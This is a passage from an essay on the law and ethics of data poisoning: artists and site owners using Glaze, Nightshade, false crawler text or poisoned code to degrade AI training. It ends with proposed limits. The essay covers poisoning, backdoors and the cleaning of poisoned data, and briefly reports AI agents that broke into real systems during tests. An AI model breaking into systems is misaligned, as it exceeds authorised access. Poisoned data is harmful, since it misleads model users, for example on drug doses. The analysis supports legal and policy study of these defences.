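Nightshade is harder to classify as a technological measure. A developer can still copy the picture and train on it exactly as before, though the resulting model is worse. Nightshade may deter developers, but so does the prospect of a lawsuit, which is not a technological measure.

If a perturbation did qualify, stripping it out would clearly be circumvention, because the definition includes "remove" and "impair". Noisy upscaling and LightShed's cleaning would both count, but detecting a treated picture and discarding it would not. The definition could also cover a developer who compressed pictures to save space and accidentally weakened their perturbations, so a judge would have good reason to avoid reading it that way.

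Some of the web tools come closer than Glaze to what section 1201 protects. Iocaine, much like SearchGuard, has software in front of the site that decides who gets the real pages, so a scraper that posed as a person to get past it might be circumventing an access control. But that claim would rest on the access control, and the owner would have the same claim if the software simply turned crawlers away. Section 1201 doesn't protect the garbage that Iocaine serves, because a machine wrote it and under US law it has no author and no copyright. A developer who filters it out of a dataset is therefore not circumventing a protection on anyone's work. The same is true of the machine-generated text from Poison Fountain.

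ShieldFont looks more like true scrambling, because the page's source code contains wrong words that only the font turns into the right ones. But the font comes with the page, so a scraper that displays the page normally and reads the words from a screenshot is using the access the owner provided.

The keyed watermark that Zhu, Yu and Gao proposed for driving footage is probably the poisoning method closest to a legally protected measure, because a licensed laboratory needs the owner's key to get usable footage. Removing the poison without the key would be rather like breaking a DVD's encryption, although a defendant could point out that anyone can watch the footage as it is.

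### The European rule

European law gives artists a better argument. The EU's Copyright Directive of 2001 requires member states to protect technology designed to prevent or restrict acts that the copyright owner has not authorised. Unlike American law, it covers the act of getting round a copy control as well as an access control. Its examples of protection include encryption, scrambling "or other transformation of the work", and an artist's lawyer could fairly describe Glaze as a transformation of the work that restricts unauthorised use.

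Whether training is an unauthorised use depends on a second directive, from 2019. It lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right in an appropriate way, such as a machine-readable notice for material online. So a notice like robots.txt, which has no effect under section 1201, can have legal force in Europe. An artist there would do best to use both a notice and a cloak. The notice would make commercial training unauthorised, and the artist could then argue that the cloak is a technical restriction on it. A cloak alone would be a poor reservation, because a developer could not be expected to read a hidden perturbation.

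The European rule has limits that would count against Nightshade. A person breaks the rule only if they know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that they are circumventing a protection. A developer whose ordinary image processing stripped an unlabelled perturbation would have a good defence, and Nightshade's makers tell artists not to label their pictures. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled in 2014 that the protection must be proportionate, in a case between Nintendo and PC Box, which sold devices that let Nintendo consoles run other software. The court told national courts to consider whether another measure would interfere less with lawful activity. Damaging a model for all its users would be hard to defend on that test when the artist could have used a cloak or blocked the crawler.

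### What would happen if poison were protected

Suppose that an American court nevertheless accepted Glaze or Nightshade as an access control. The DMCA allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, the range that Google sought from SerpApi. If a court counted each picture as one act, a company that cleaned 100,000 treated pictures would owe:

100,000 × $200 = $20 million at least

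100,000 × $2,500 = $250 million at most

Artists might think it fair to hold developers liable for removing cloaks from work used without permission, but developers also clean data to protect users. Compression and noisy upscaling can weaken many kinds of hidden alteration, and a developer would usually apply such a treatment to a whole dataset. A company worried about backdoors would then also strip artists' cloaks, and the definition of circumvention has no exception for good motives.

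Section 1201 also has no exception for a plaintiff with a bad motive. A carmaker that altered its own photographs to steer an image generator towards its brand would own the copyright in them, just as an artist does. On a broad reading of section 1201, it could sue a developer who cleaned them, and the law would then be directly protecting hostile poison. The carmaker would have to come forward and explain its pictures to a judge, which most attackers would rather avoid, but a company might be able to pass off the alteration as protection against copying.

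Developers would still have one lawful defence, which is to discard any picture that a detector flags. This would protect a model's users but lose some data, and it is also what many artists want. The damage to security would therefore be smaller than it first appears, and would fall mainly on developers who cannot tell treated pictures from clean ones and so rely on cleaning everything.

If a court called the perturbation a copy control, a company could clean its own dataset without violating section 1201, but a researcher who released a program for doing so could be liable. A large developer that wrote its own cleaning program might also avoid liability, unless the court held that building one for internal use counts as manufacturing it. Small developers and outside testers would be hurt most because they depend on published tools.

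Researchers can't count on the section's permanent exceptions either. One covers research on encryption, and a perturbation isn't encryption. Another covers testing the security of a computer system with its owner's permission, not removing a cloak from somebody's painting. The researchers who exposed Glaze's weaknesses would therefore need another defence. They could argue, as Felten did, that a paper is speech and not a tool, or they could argue that their program's main purpose is to measure how well a protection works.

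A takedown request can also remove a tool without any court ruling. GitHub took down youtube-dl, the program from which YT-DLP descends, after such a request, and restored it when developers objected and the company learned more about how it worked. GitHub says in its *Yout amicus* (2023) that the episode led it to overhaul how it handles these requests. A university or small company that received a similar request about a cloak remover might not have the lawyers to investigate it.

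A related issue arose in the exemption round that ended in October 2024, when researchers asked for permission to get round protections on generative AI systems to test them for bias and other faults. Supporters called this AI trustworthiness research. The Librarian refused the exemption on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The Register accepted that the research was valuable, but found that the obstacles came mostly from the companies' control of their own platforms, such as their power to close a researcher's account, which an exemption from section 1201 would not have changed. She also concluded that some of the techniques, such as writing prompts that get past a model's safeguards, did not appear to circumvent an access control, so researchers needed no exemption for them.

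Someone who removes a perturbation could rely on the same reasoning, because a person who bypasses no access control needs no exemption. But the finding concerned chatbots and other AI systems, not pictures, and it does not bind a court. The present exemptions expire in October 2027. A cautious laboratory could request one that covers removing perturbations for research or to secure a dataset, but it would not allow staff to share the program they used to remove them.

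## Whether poisoning one's own work is lawful

Section 1201 applies to people who remove a protection, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, might apply to the person who adds the poison. Breen reported in *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models* that some critics call Nightshade akin to illegal hacking. However, most of the Act punishes people who access a computer without permission, and an artist who posts a picture doesn't do that.

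The exception is the offence of causing damage in section 1030(a)(5)(A). It covers anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation (GovInfo's official text, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*). Courts treat practically any computer connected to the internet as protected.

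Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, applied this offence to data poisoning and found a prima facie violation, meaning one that stands unless the defendant can rebut it. They were considering a customer of an AI service who feeds it bad inputs that it then learns from, as Twitter users did with Tay. Artists and site owners are in a different position because the developer comes to their sites to collect the data.

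### The damage offence, element by element

Suppose an artist posts one picture treated with Nightshade, a site owner sends false text only to crawlers, and an anonymous programmer uploads poisoned code to GitHub.

All three transmit information, but the artist transmits it to the company that hosts the portfolio, and it reaches a developer only when a crawler requests it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, ruling on another part of the CFAA, lifted an order that had barred Perplexity's AI agent from shopping on Amazon for its users. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* explains that the judges thought the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's site with the tool's help. The artist could argue by analogy that whoever runs the crawler causes the download. That would be harder for the site owner to argue, because the owner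 set up the server to recognise crawlers and send them a special reply.

Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reported a general view that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably not violated the CFAA when their agents broke into real systems during tests, partly because the Act requires intentional access and no person had decided to break in. Poisoners don't access any system, but they lack this defence because the damage offence doesn't require access and they decide to send the poison.

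Intent is easier to prove against some poisoners than others. A prosecutor must show that the defendant meant to cause damage, not just that they knew it might follow. The artist who used Nightshade could claim to have wanted only to deter scraping, although the tool's makers call it "a poison attack". Poison Fountain's website says the project wants to "inflict damage" on AI systems, and "damage" is the word the statute uses, but a site owner who joined in response to excessive crawling could deny sharing that aim. The uploader would find it hardest to deny intent, at least if the tool was Slopinator, whose author openly hopes to wreck future models.

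The Act defines damage as anything that makes a computer system, or its programs or data, less sound or less available. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) considered an experiment in which poisoned health data changed the recommended dose for a tenth of patients by 359%. They thought such an attack could plausibly violate the Act. They were less sure about systems with an open-ended purpose, and asked when harmless inputs become malicious and when a model counts as damaged.

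The Act's definition of loss adds to the doubt, because it includes the cost of restoring a system "to its condition prior to the offense". A model trained from scratch on poisoned data has no better condition to be restored to, unlike a chatbot that worked until somebody corrupted it. A court might still find damage, since the developer would have had a sounder model without the poison.

It would usually be harder to prove that a particular defendant caused the damage. One treated picture has no measurable effect on a large model, so the artist has probably not completed the offence. Attempts are also criminal, but a jury would have to believe that the artist meant a single picture to damage the model. The site owner may serve thousands of false pages, but few of them seem to reach training data. If the uploader's code corrupts the files of a programmer who runs it, that is ordinary computer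 damage, and a prosecutor might not need to mention AI.

Artists whose work has been scraped have the most room to argue over the element of authorisation. In 2011 the Sixth Circuit considered a claim against a labour union that had flooded a homebuilder, Pulte Homes, with calls and emails. The court held that the union had not accessed the company's systems without authorisation, because anybody could call or email, but it let the claim under the damage offence proceed. A developer could similarly argue that a crawler's request for a page doesn't give permission to damage a model. The artist could reply that the union forced its messages on Pulte, whereas the developer chose to take the artist's work, perhaps after being asked not to.

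The basic maximum sentence on conviction is one year in prison. It rises to ten years if the offence causes losses of at least $5,000 within a year, affects ten or more computers, threatens public safety or might alter someone's medical care. Investigation costs count as loss and commercial models run on many machines, so proven damage to a well-known model would almost certainly meet one of these conditions. If the offender recklessly causes a death, the maximum is life.

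The uploader has also broken GitHub's terms of service. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), many courts once let website owners use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against anyone who violated their terms. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in Van Buren v. United States in 2021, as Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues had predicted, so a breach of terms alone is now much less likely to violate it.

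Data poisoning might also count as fraud. In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Scheffler (2025) found that attacks on AI can involve the kind of false information that anti-fraud laws cover. Federal wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so it would apply more readily to a carmaker that steered an image generator towards its own brand than to a protester who gains nothing.

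### Britain and the European Union

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | CFAA, section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3 | Directive 2013/40 on attacks against information systems |
| Conduct | Causing a transmission | Any unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Entering, sending or altering data "without right" |
| State of mind | Intent to damage | Intent to impair, or recklessness | Intent |
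| Harm required | Damage, unless the charge is attempt | None | Serious disruption of a system, or damage to data |

The British offence fits data poisoning best. It covers anyone who intends to impair "the reliability of any such data" held in a computer, even if they have no particular computer in mind. Recklessness is enough, so an artist who wanted only to protect a portfolio, but knew the poisoning might damage a model, could risk liability. The artist could argue that it was reasonable to risk the damage.

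A British prosecutor must also prove that the artist knew the act was unauthorised. In 2006 an English court considered the case of a teenager who had bombarded his former employer with emails. It held that a company that accepts email implicitly consents to ordinary messages, but not to messages meant to disrupt its system. The case resembles Pulte's, and an artist could argue in response to either that the developer collected the picture itself rather than being sent it.

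The EU directive, which member states must write into their criminal law, is more lenient. It covers only serious interference with a system and lets states exempt minor cases, which should protect someone who poisons only one picture or one small website.

Both laws also apply to toolmakers. The directive requires states to punish people who distribute a program designed mainly for these offences if they intend others to commit them with it. British law punishes people who supply a program even if they only believe that someone is likely to commit the offence with it. Nightshade's makers are therefore safe only if artists who use the program are not committing an offence. The CFAA has no similar rule for tools that cause damage, although a prosecutor could charge a toolmaker with conspiracy or with aiding a user.

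### Who could sue

A developer is the obvious plaintiff. The CFAA lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue within two years, if the losses reach $5,000 or the violation caused one of the more serious kinds of harm. A developer could also sue for trespass to its computers. But in 2003 California's Supreme Court rejected such a claim by Intel against a former employee who had emailed thousands of its staff, because the emails had not harmed the computers.

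Taking the data without permission would not automatically defeat the developer's claim. Judges can refuse an injunction to someone who has behaved badly in the same matter, but that doctrine is less useful against a claim for money. The lack of permission would help the artist more against a fraud claim, where the developer must show that it reasonably relied on a false statement. A developer that had ignored a notice to keep out could hardly say that it trusted the site.

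Courts also haven't settled when scraping is wrongful. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco held that Anthropic had made fair use of books it bought and trained on, but not of pirated copies it kept in a library. If a developer copied an artist's picture lawfully, the artist can't treat the copying as theft.

Developers have a practical reason not to sue artists who poison their work. To prove that a picture damaged its model, a company would have to admit that it copied the picture, and the artist could respond with a copyright claim. US law allows awards of up to $150,000 for each registered work a company wilfully infringes, far more than most artists could pay in damages.

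A developer with a licence does not face these difficulties. An artist who sold pictures for training and secretly treated them with Nightshade would breach the contract and probably be liable for fraud.

People hurt by a poisoned model could also have claims. Under American tort law, someone who knowingly makes a false statement can be liable for a physical injury it leads to if they should have realised that a person was likely to act on it in a way that risked such injury. This applies even if somebody other than the injured person relied on the statement. Someone whose page served crawlers false drug doses could fall under this rule if a chatbot repeated them. The injured person would still have to trace the chatbot's answer to that page, which the tracing methods described earlier can't yet do for a web-scale corpus.

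The law treats honest mistakes differently. Two readers who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia sued its publisher. The Ninth Circuit rejected their suit in 1991 because the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. A poisoner who wrote the errors deliberately could not rely on that decision. An artist whose picture makes an image generator draw a cow instead of a car faces little risk under either rule, since nobody is likely to be injured.

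The injured person might prefer to sue the developer, which is easier to find and has more money. Siva Kumar and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that courts had no industry standard for telling careful developers from negligent ones. In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a company whose defective product injures someone remains fully liable to the victim even if a third party such as Poison Fountain contributed to the injury, though the company may be able to recover the money from the third party.

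### Traps for trespassers

Creators often describe poisoning as self-defence. *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI*, a law student's article in Fordham IPLJ, argues that artists have full power to decide what they put on their own work. It calls Glaze defensive and Nightshade more aggressive, and remarks that the best defence is a good offence. That remark would hurt an artist's legal case, because the right to defend property covers reasonable force to stop an intrusion but not retaliation.

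Courts worked out these limits in cases about spring guns, which fire when an intruder touches a wire or opens a door. The best-known American case is Katko v. Briney. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that people had broken into for years. They boarded up the windows and posted no-trespassing signs, and in 1967 they rigged a shotgun to fire at anyone who opened a bedroom door. Marvin Katko came to take old bottles and jars, and when he opened the door, the gun blew away part of his leg.

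Katko pleaded guilty to theft, but a jury awarded him $30,000 from the Brineys, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award in 1971. The court held that owners may not use a device to inflict an injury they would have no right to inflict in person, and that human life and limb rank above property in law. Katko was entitled to that protection despite his crime.

The case doesn't forbid Nightshade, because Nightshade doesn't physically injure anyone. A milder rule for less dangerous devices, such as barbed wire, is more relevant. Under the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often rely on, an owner whose device hurts a deliberate intruder isn't liable if the device was reasonable and necessary, and either it was customary or the owner took care to warn people about it.

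By analogy, an artist would have to explain why blocking crawlers or using Glaze was not enough, and would probably fail the warning requirement, because Nightshade's makers advise against labeling the images. But a customary device needs no warning, so toleration could change the law here. If enough artists openly used Nightshade for long enough, a judge might accept it as a usual way to protect pictures. A site that served false text to crawlers could then try the same argument, but it would have to show that false text was also customary and was a reasonable way to keep crawlers out.

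An older English case, Bird v. Holbrook, concerns harm to bystanders. After a thief stole his valuable tulips, Holbrook set a spring gun in his walled garden. He asked an acquaintance not to mention it, because a warning might keep the thief from being caught. The gun instead wounded a young man who had climbed the wall to retrieve a neighbour's peahen, and in 1828 the court found Holbrook liable. Nightshade's users leave their pictures unlabelled for the same reason that Holbrook kept quiet, and their poisoning can also harm people who have taken nothing. It may affect a researcher who has permission to use a picture, or the users of a model trained on it.

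### What developers must do about poison

European regulators put the burden of dealing with data poisoning mainly on developers. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data, explicitly including data poisoning. The data must also be as free of errors as possible.

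The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Whether the duty to protect against poisoning binds anyone yet depends on that postponement. Since August 2025, separate rules have required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity, though they don't mention poisoning by name.

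An ordinary image generator is not a high-risk system, so the explicit duty would seldom apply to the models that Nightshade targets. It matters more for false text and code, which could end up in a model used in a hiring tool or a medical device. The duty doesn't depend on the poisoner's motive, so a developer would have to guard against a protester's false text as well as a fraudster's. The duty also doesn't make poisoning lawful. In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, three Monash University academics called the legal status of individuals who poison data "less clear" and noted that American or British computer crime laws might apply.

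### No test case yet

There seems to be no reported prosecution or lawsuit over protective poisoning, and no bill to permit, ban or excuse it, though a private settlement or an obscure state bill could easily go unnoticed. Congress has been working on related problems. In October, Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported on a proposal to help AI companies stop foreign rivals from copying their models. That bill addresses the copying of models rather than the supply of unwanted training data.

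Other drafts would make developers more responsible for harm their models cause. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes one that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, and *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Law360) covers another that would make it easier for injured people to sue them. Either could give developers a stronger reason to clean their data.

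Australia has come closest to giving official approval. According to Stuff, the Australian Federal Police and Monash University created Silverer, a tool that lets people alter their personal pictures so that others can't use them in deepfakes. Its purpose is closer to Glaze's than to Nightshade's. Still, the police helped build it, so they evidently don't regard every attempt to mislead an AI model as an attack.

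The lack of clear law deters institutions more than individuals. A museum or newspaper that asks a lawyer about poisoning its website will hear that the CFAA might apply and will probably choose to block crawlers instead, while an anonymous programmer won't ask. So the people who set the example are likely to be those who care least about the law, and they can point out that nobody has been charged.

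Much will also depend on who the first defendant is. If prosecutors first charged someone who uploaded destructive code, a judge might define damage broadly enough to cover Nightshade too. If a company sued a sympathetic illustrator, a judge might rule that people who publish on their own sites transmit nothing to visiting crawlers, and a propagandist with a website could rely on the same ruling. Judges could avoid both results by deciding such cases on intent and the harm the defendant caused, which distinguish an illustrator from a propagandist much better than who sent the file.

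## The moral case for toleration and the limits proposed

Judges and legislators have not decided whether people may poison their own work, so the debate over tolerating it is largely moral. Defenders appeal to property, deterrence, the tradition of civil disobedience and the needs of people with little power. Someone can accept one of these arguments for Nightshade and still reject it for Poison Fountain.

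### Defending one's own work

The simplest defence of data poisoning is that it harms only people who take data without permission. T.J. Thomson, a media researcher in Australia, suggests seeing it as an innovative response to an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users, and compares it to the make-up patterns that artists devised to counter facial recognition. In the student presentation *Data Poisoning as Resistance*, Schöttner (2026) quotes the researchers Adomaitis and Oak, who observe that people who attack models to protect their privacy are often responding to earlier misuse.

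Make-up changes only how a camera reads the wearer, but Nightshade changes a model that other people use. Some of those people rely on AI for things that matter more than pictures. Schöttner cites figures for medical imaging, where 200 to 400 poisoned images had a success rate of 65 to 85% in datasets of 100,000 to a million. These figures show how serious poisoned images could be, but they don't show that Nightshade endangers patients, because medical images come mostly from hospitals rather than artists' portfolios. False text and code are a more direct threat. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose may get a wrong answer because the model learned from a false page, even though that person took nothing from the site's owner.

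A defender can reply that the developer is to blame because it took the material, failed to check it and sold the result. The developer is partly to blame, but two people can be responsible for the same harm. Suppose the thief in the hot-sauce comparison resells the stolen lunches from a stall, and the lunches' owner knows it. Most people would blame the thief if a customer got a mouthful of hot sauce, but they would blame the owner too if it were rat poison. An image generator that draws a cow instead of a car is like the hot sauce, and a model that gives false medical advice is like the rat poison.

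Another reply, that a single treated picture harms nobody, is true, but Brown Political Review's *Pick Your Poison* points out that Nightshade depends on many artists acting together. Artists who count on that combined effect to punish a company can't deny responsibility for it when it also affects the company's users.

### Making licences cheaper than scraping

Shan and colleagues defend Nightshade by its effect on developers. They hope it will make unauthorised training costly enough that companies negotiate for licences. Put as a formula, a company that cares only about money will go on scraping as long as:

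C + p × D < L

If collecting and cleaning the pictures costs $1 million, repairing a model damaged by poison costs $20 million and licences cost $10 million, scraping is cheaper on average than licensing until the chance of damage reaches 45%. These figures are invented for illustration.

The Nightshade team argued that D is high because nobody has a practical way to make a large image generator forget particular pictures. The company would have to go back to an older version. They also expected C to be high, because a filter has to check millions or billions of pictures. LightShed has since weakened the argument, because p falls close to zero if a developer can detect nearly every treated picture.

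Deterrence also works only if a company can avoid the poison by behaving well. People repost pictures, often on sites that allow crawling, so a developer that honours an artist's opt-out may still collect a poisoned copy elsewhere. Undeclared poison then harms developers whether or not they honour opt-outs, so it gives them no reason to change their behaviour.

Small and open developers might also suffer more than the large companies that artists are angriest with. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Shan and colleagues put the cost of training the first version of Stable Diffusion at about $600,000, which a volunteer project could hardly afford to pay twice. They also name small companies, including NovelAI and Scenario, that keep updating public models with their own new data. Small updates dilute poison less. Small developers are more likely to depend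 on public filters, which don't check whether content is correct.

A small developer can often reuse a dataset that predates Nightshade, while a large company that wants current material has to keep crawling the web. Small developers may also ignore opt-outs more often, whereas larger companies have promised to respect robots.txt, according to the Nightshade team. Even if copyright law becomes stricter, according to Brown Political Review, owners may be able to enforce it only against larger companies, with little to stop individuals from training models at home. An artist could reasonably argue that poisoning should affect the people against whom the law can't be enforced.

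Small developers therefore probably lose more from each poisoned picture, but they may not collect as many. The artist's answer also doesn't help a volunteer project that respects opt-outs but picks up a reposted copy. If deterrence succeeded, large companies would still have an advantage, because they can afford the licences.

### Civil disobedience

In the April 2026 article that Stuff republished, the three Monash academics also argued that data poisoning may be ethical civil disobedience when AI companies, with the state's approval, affect people's rights to privacy, copyright or secure work. They compared poisoners to Rosa Parks and to hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes. These comparisons support different conclusions, because Parks broke a segregation law openly and police arrested her, while salting sugar bowls depends on secrecy and spoils the guests'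 coffee.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* takes the most widely accepted definition from the philosopher John Rawls, who defined civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or government policies. On this view, people who break the law in this way accept the legal consequences to show that they respect the law in general. Rawls also thought that they should normally have tried legal means first.

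An artist who poisons data in secret fails the test of openness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts civil disobedience with tree-spiking, a form of environmental sabotage meant mainly to stop people cutting down trees, not to communicate with them. Undeclared poisoning resembles tree-spiking. Some philosophers accept a covert act if the person later takes responsibility for it, as Edward Snowden did after leaking secret documents.

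Artists can poison their pictures openly without labelling any of them. Mignon Zakuga told a magazine, under her own name, that she runs each of her pictures through Nightshade. A developer who knows this can leave out her whole portfolio. The anonymous people behind Poison Fountain and Slopinator do not take responsibility in this way.

Artists who sign their work can also accept the consequences, although nobody has yet faced any. If they turn out to be breaking no law, they are not engaged in disobedience and have less to justify.

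Rawls excluded acts likely to injure people from civil disobedience. Other philosophers allow minor damage to property if it clearly relates to the protest, and poisoned pictures of dogs might qualify. False medical text would not, because somebody could act on it and be hurt. Calling an act non-violent does little to show that it is acceptable, since a lawful strike by ambulance workers may do more harm than minor vandalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

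Whether poisoning is a last resort depends on what else the person can do. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, distinguishes poisoning from a "data strike", in which people delete or withhold their work. Some fan fiction writers have taken their stories offline, while others have written sexually explicit ones to spoil the training data. Illustrators who withhold all their work also hide it from clients, so those who have already tried opt-outs can fairly claim to have run out of milder options, but a site owner who has never tried blocking crawlers cannot.

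Rawls set another condition that people seldom mention in this debate. He thought groups with equally good grievances should coordinate their disobedience, because respect for the law might break down if many of them disobeyed at once. Artists, writers, programmers and opponents of AI all have grievances, and their poison can end up in the same web-scale corpora, but nobody coordinates how much they add.

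The Monash academics themselves raise the most serious objection, which is that people trust AI too much and may go on relying on it after its answers get worse, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist. Bad answers might make people more sceptical when the error is obvious, such as when a generator draws a cow instead of a car, but few people would notice a subtle error in a program or a drug dose. Wilkowski, who discusses the Monash article, also doubts that these methods amount to resistance against the exploitation of creative work.

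A theory that doesn't require openness might better justify covert poisoning. In *Disruptive Disobedience*, Edyvane and Kulenovic argue that secret and anonymous lawbreaking can be right when it disrupts practices that exclude people from acting as citizens. They test the idea on the case of Aaron Swartz, an activist who secretly downloaded more than 4.8 million articles from JSTOR, a library of academic journals, because he believed everyone should have access to them.

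Artists only partly fit this theory. They had little say in how companies used their work, but they can still vote, sue and campaign. Swartz is also an awkward precedent for them. He copied other people's work in bulk without permission and left the originals intact, which is much closer to scraping than to poisoning.

### Weapons of the weak

The theory of obfuscation offers a defence that doesn't depend on lawbreaking. Obfuscation means deliberately adding ambiguous, confusing or misleading information to interfere with surveillance and data collection. In *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, Brunton and Nissenbaum describe an ordinary person in a large city whom cameras record from the moment she leaves her apartment. They argue that people can't realistically refuse such collection without giving up much of normal life. Nissenbaum helped to create TrackMeNot, a program that hides a person's web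 searches among fake ones.

Brunton and Nissenbaum borrow the phrase "weapons of the weak" from the political scientist James C. Scott, who used it for small acts of defiance by Malaysian peasants, such as deliberately working slowly. An artist who has to post pictures to find clients is in a similar position. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), a paper on disguising a writer's style by swapping letters for lookalikes, defends data poisoning in much the same way, as an approximate response to unequal ownership of data and violations of privacy, but rejects vigilantism.

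Brunton and Nissenbaum hold that data pollution requires both a good cause and proportionate means, and that people should look for less harmful alternatives. Corrupting one's own data trail is easier to defend than corrupting other people's data or a whole system. They think data pollution is wrong only when there is an ethical reason to protect the data, as with a public health database.

By these standards, Glaze is easy to defend because it affects only copies of the artist's own style. Nightshade is harder to defend, although its users could question whether a company's image generator deserves the same protection as a health database. There is a stronger case for protecting a language model that people consult about their health, so false text is harder to defend than altered pictures.

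In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a review of Brunton and Nissenbaum's book for Issues in Science and Technology, Neil Chilson doubted that obfuscation especially suits the weak, since people with money and staff can do more of it. After Russia's 2011 parliamentary election, for example, allies of the government used automated Twitter accounts to flood protesters' hashtags with nonsense and pro-government messages. Chilson also wrote that "targeted advertising is not targeted killing," and thought the case for obfuscation was much weaker against companies than against governments.

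Brunton and Nissenbaum reply that powerful people rarely need obfuscation because they have money, lawyers and force. This is not very convincing for training data. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network, if analysts are right about it, uses much the same method. Large companies are interested too. Shan and colleagues suggested that Disney could use Nightshade on its pictures of Cinderella, and reported that several companies in creative industries wanted to use the tool. Artists may still need it, but people who write rules tolerating poisoning can't assume that the poisoner is weak.

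Chilson objected that people who obfuscate are free riding, because they keep using a service while corrupting the data that helps pay for it. This objection has less force here, since an artist who never uses an image generator gets nothing from it.

### Judging by motive or by conduct

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, question the habit of calling everyone who interferes with a model an attacker. When the Pentagon's DARPA announced a programme to make machine learning safe and impossible to deceive, it did not say whom the systems needed protection from or who might deceive them. Those people might be protesters trying to escape facial recognition. Albert and colleagues argue that the system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence stops both. They want vendors to refuse to strengthen such systems for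 customers who might use them against protesters.

If poison looks the same whatever its purpose, that is a good reason not to treat every poisoner as a criminal. But it also supports the main argument against giving artists a special permission, because outsiders cannot check a permission that depends on motive, and a fraudster will claim to have an artist's motive. A court can question a defendant about intent, but a developer has only the file, and the public may have only a pseudonym.

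The Australian Federal Police's *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime* openly calls Silverer "data poisoning". Silverer's aims include stopping criminals from making child abuse material and extremist propaganda. Few people would object to that, but even when poisoning is official, nobody could tell its purpose from an altered picture.

A rule about conduct would depend on whose work a person altered, where they put it and whether they declared it. It would apply equally to the police, an illustrator and a carmaker. This removes much of the difficulty, but a carmaker that wanted a generator to favour its brand could alter its own photographs and still obey a rule that people may poison only their own work. Some conduct is also hard to detect, since a skilled attacker can hide a backdoor in data that looks ordinary.

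A duty to give notice deals with the carmaker better. If the company declares the altered photographs, developers can leave them out and the scheme fails. If it doesn't, it has broken the rule, and nobody needs to prove why it altered them.

### Six possible rules

At least six rules could limit protective poisoning. The ratings below describe how far each would block the routes by which toleration might encourage hostile poisoning. These ratings are judgements, because nobody has tried the rules in practice.

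| Rule | Know-how | Justification | Cover | Law | Cost to creators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison only your own work | No | Partly | Slightly | Partly | Small, except for artists who have sold their rights |
| Give public notice | No | Largely | Largely | Largely | High for those who want to punish developers |
| State no false facts | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Writers and programmers lose their main method |
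| Plant no backdoors | Partly | Slightly | Partly | Partly | Owners lose one way to prove copying |
| Stay out of shared repositories | No | Partly | Partly, for code | Slightly | Programmers can't protect code they share |
| Give up poison for an enforceable opt-out | Slightly | Largely | Largely | Largely | Creators must rely on enforcement |

Allowing people to poison only their own work would rule out most of what Slopinator does, but would let site owners serve false text from their own pages. It also conflicts with the needs of programmers. Stuff mentions CoProtector, a tool for protecting open-source code against AI training. The programmer owns the code, but other people download and run it. A rule against poisoning shared repositories would protect those people without burdening artists.

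A ban on false information would do the most to protect people who rely on AI for health or code. It would probably allow Nightshade, because its images have true captions and people looking at them see what the captions describe. It would prohibit Poison Fountain and ShieldFont, but site owners could still use mazes of factually accurate pages, as Cloudflare does. The ban would also remove the kind of protective poison that investigators find hardest to distinguish from an attack.

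Banning backdoors would not hinder artists either, since neither Glaze nor Nightshade uses a trigger. It would affect dataset owners, because Zhu and colleagues note that some researchers have used harmless backdoors to prove that somebody trained a model on their data. Those owners could leave a faint trace in their pictures instead. If every respectable tool avoided triggers, a trigger would be good evidence of a hostile poisoner.

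Public notice, such as a label, a website statement or a watermark, would block more of the routes open to attackers than any of the other limits, because an attacker could no longer pass off undeclared poison as accepted practice. Creators would like it least, because it warns companies about the poison and doesn't stop them from cleaning the pictures and training on them.

Notice is therefore fair to creators only if developers have to respect it, which an enforceable opt-out would require. Creators would give up undeclared poison, and developers that trained on work marked as off limits would face a substantial penalty. This is the only one of the six rules that places a duty on developers, and it would remove the grievance that made many people sympathise with poisoning. It would be hard to enforce against small or foreign developers and people who train models at home. It would also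 do nothing about models that companies have already trained, and it would not satisfy Poison Fountain's founders, who object to AI itself.

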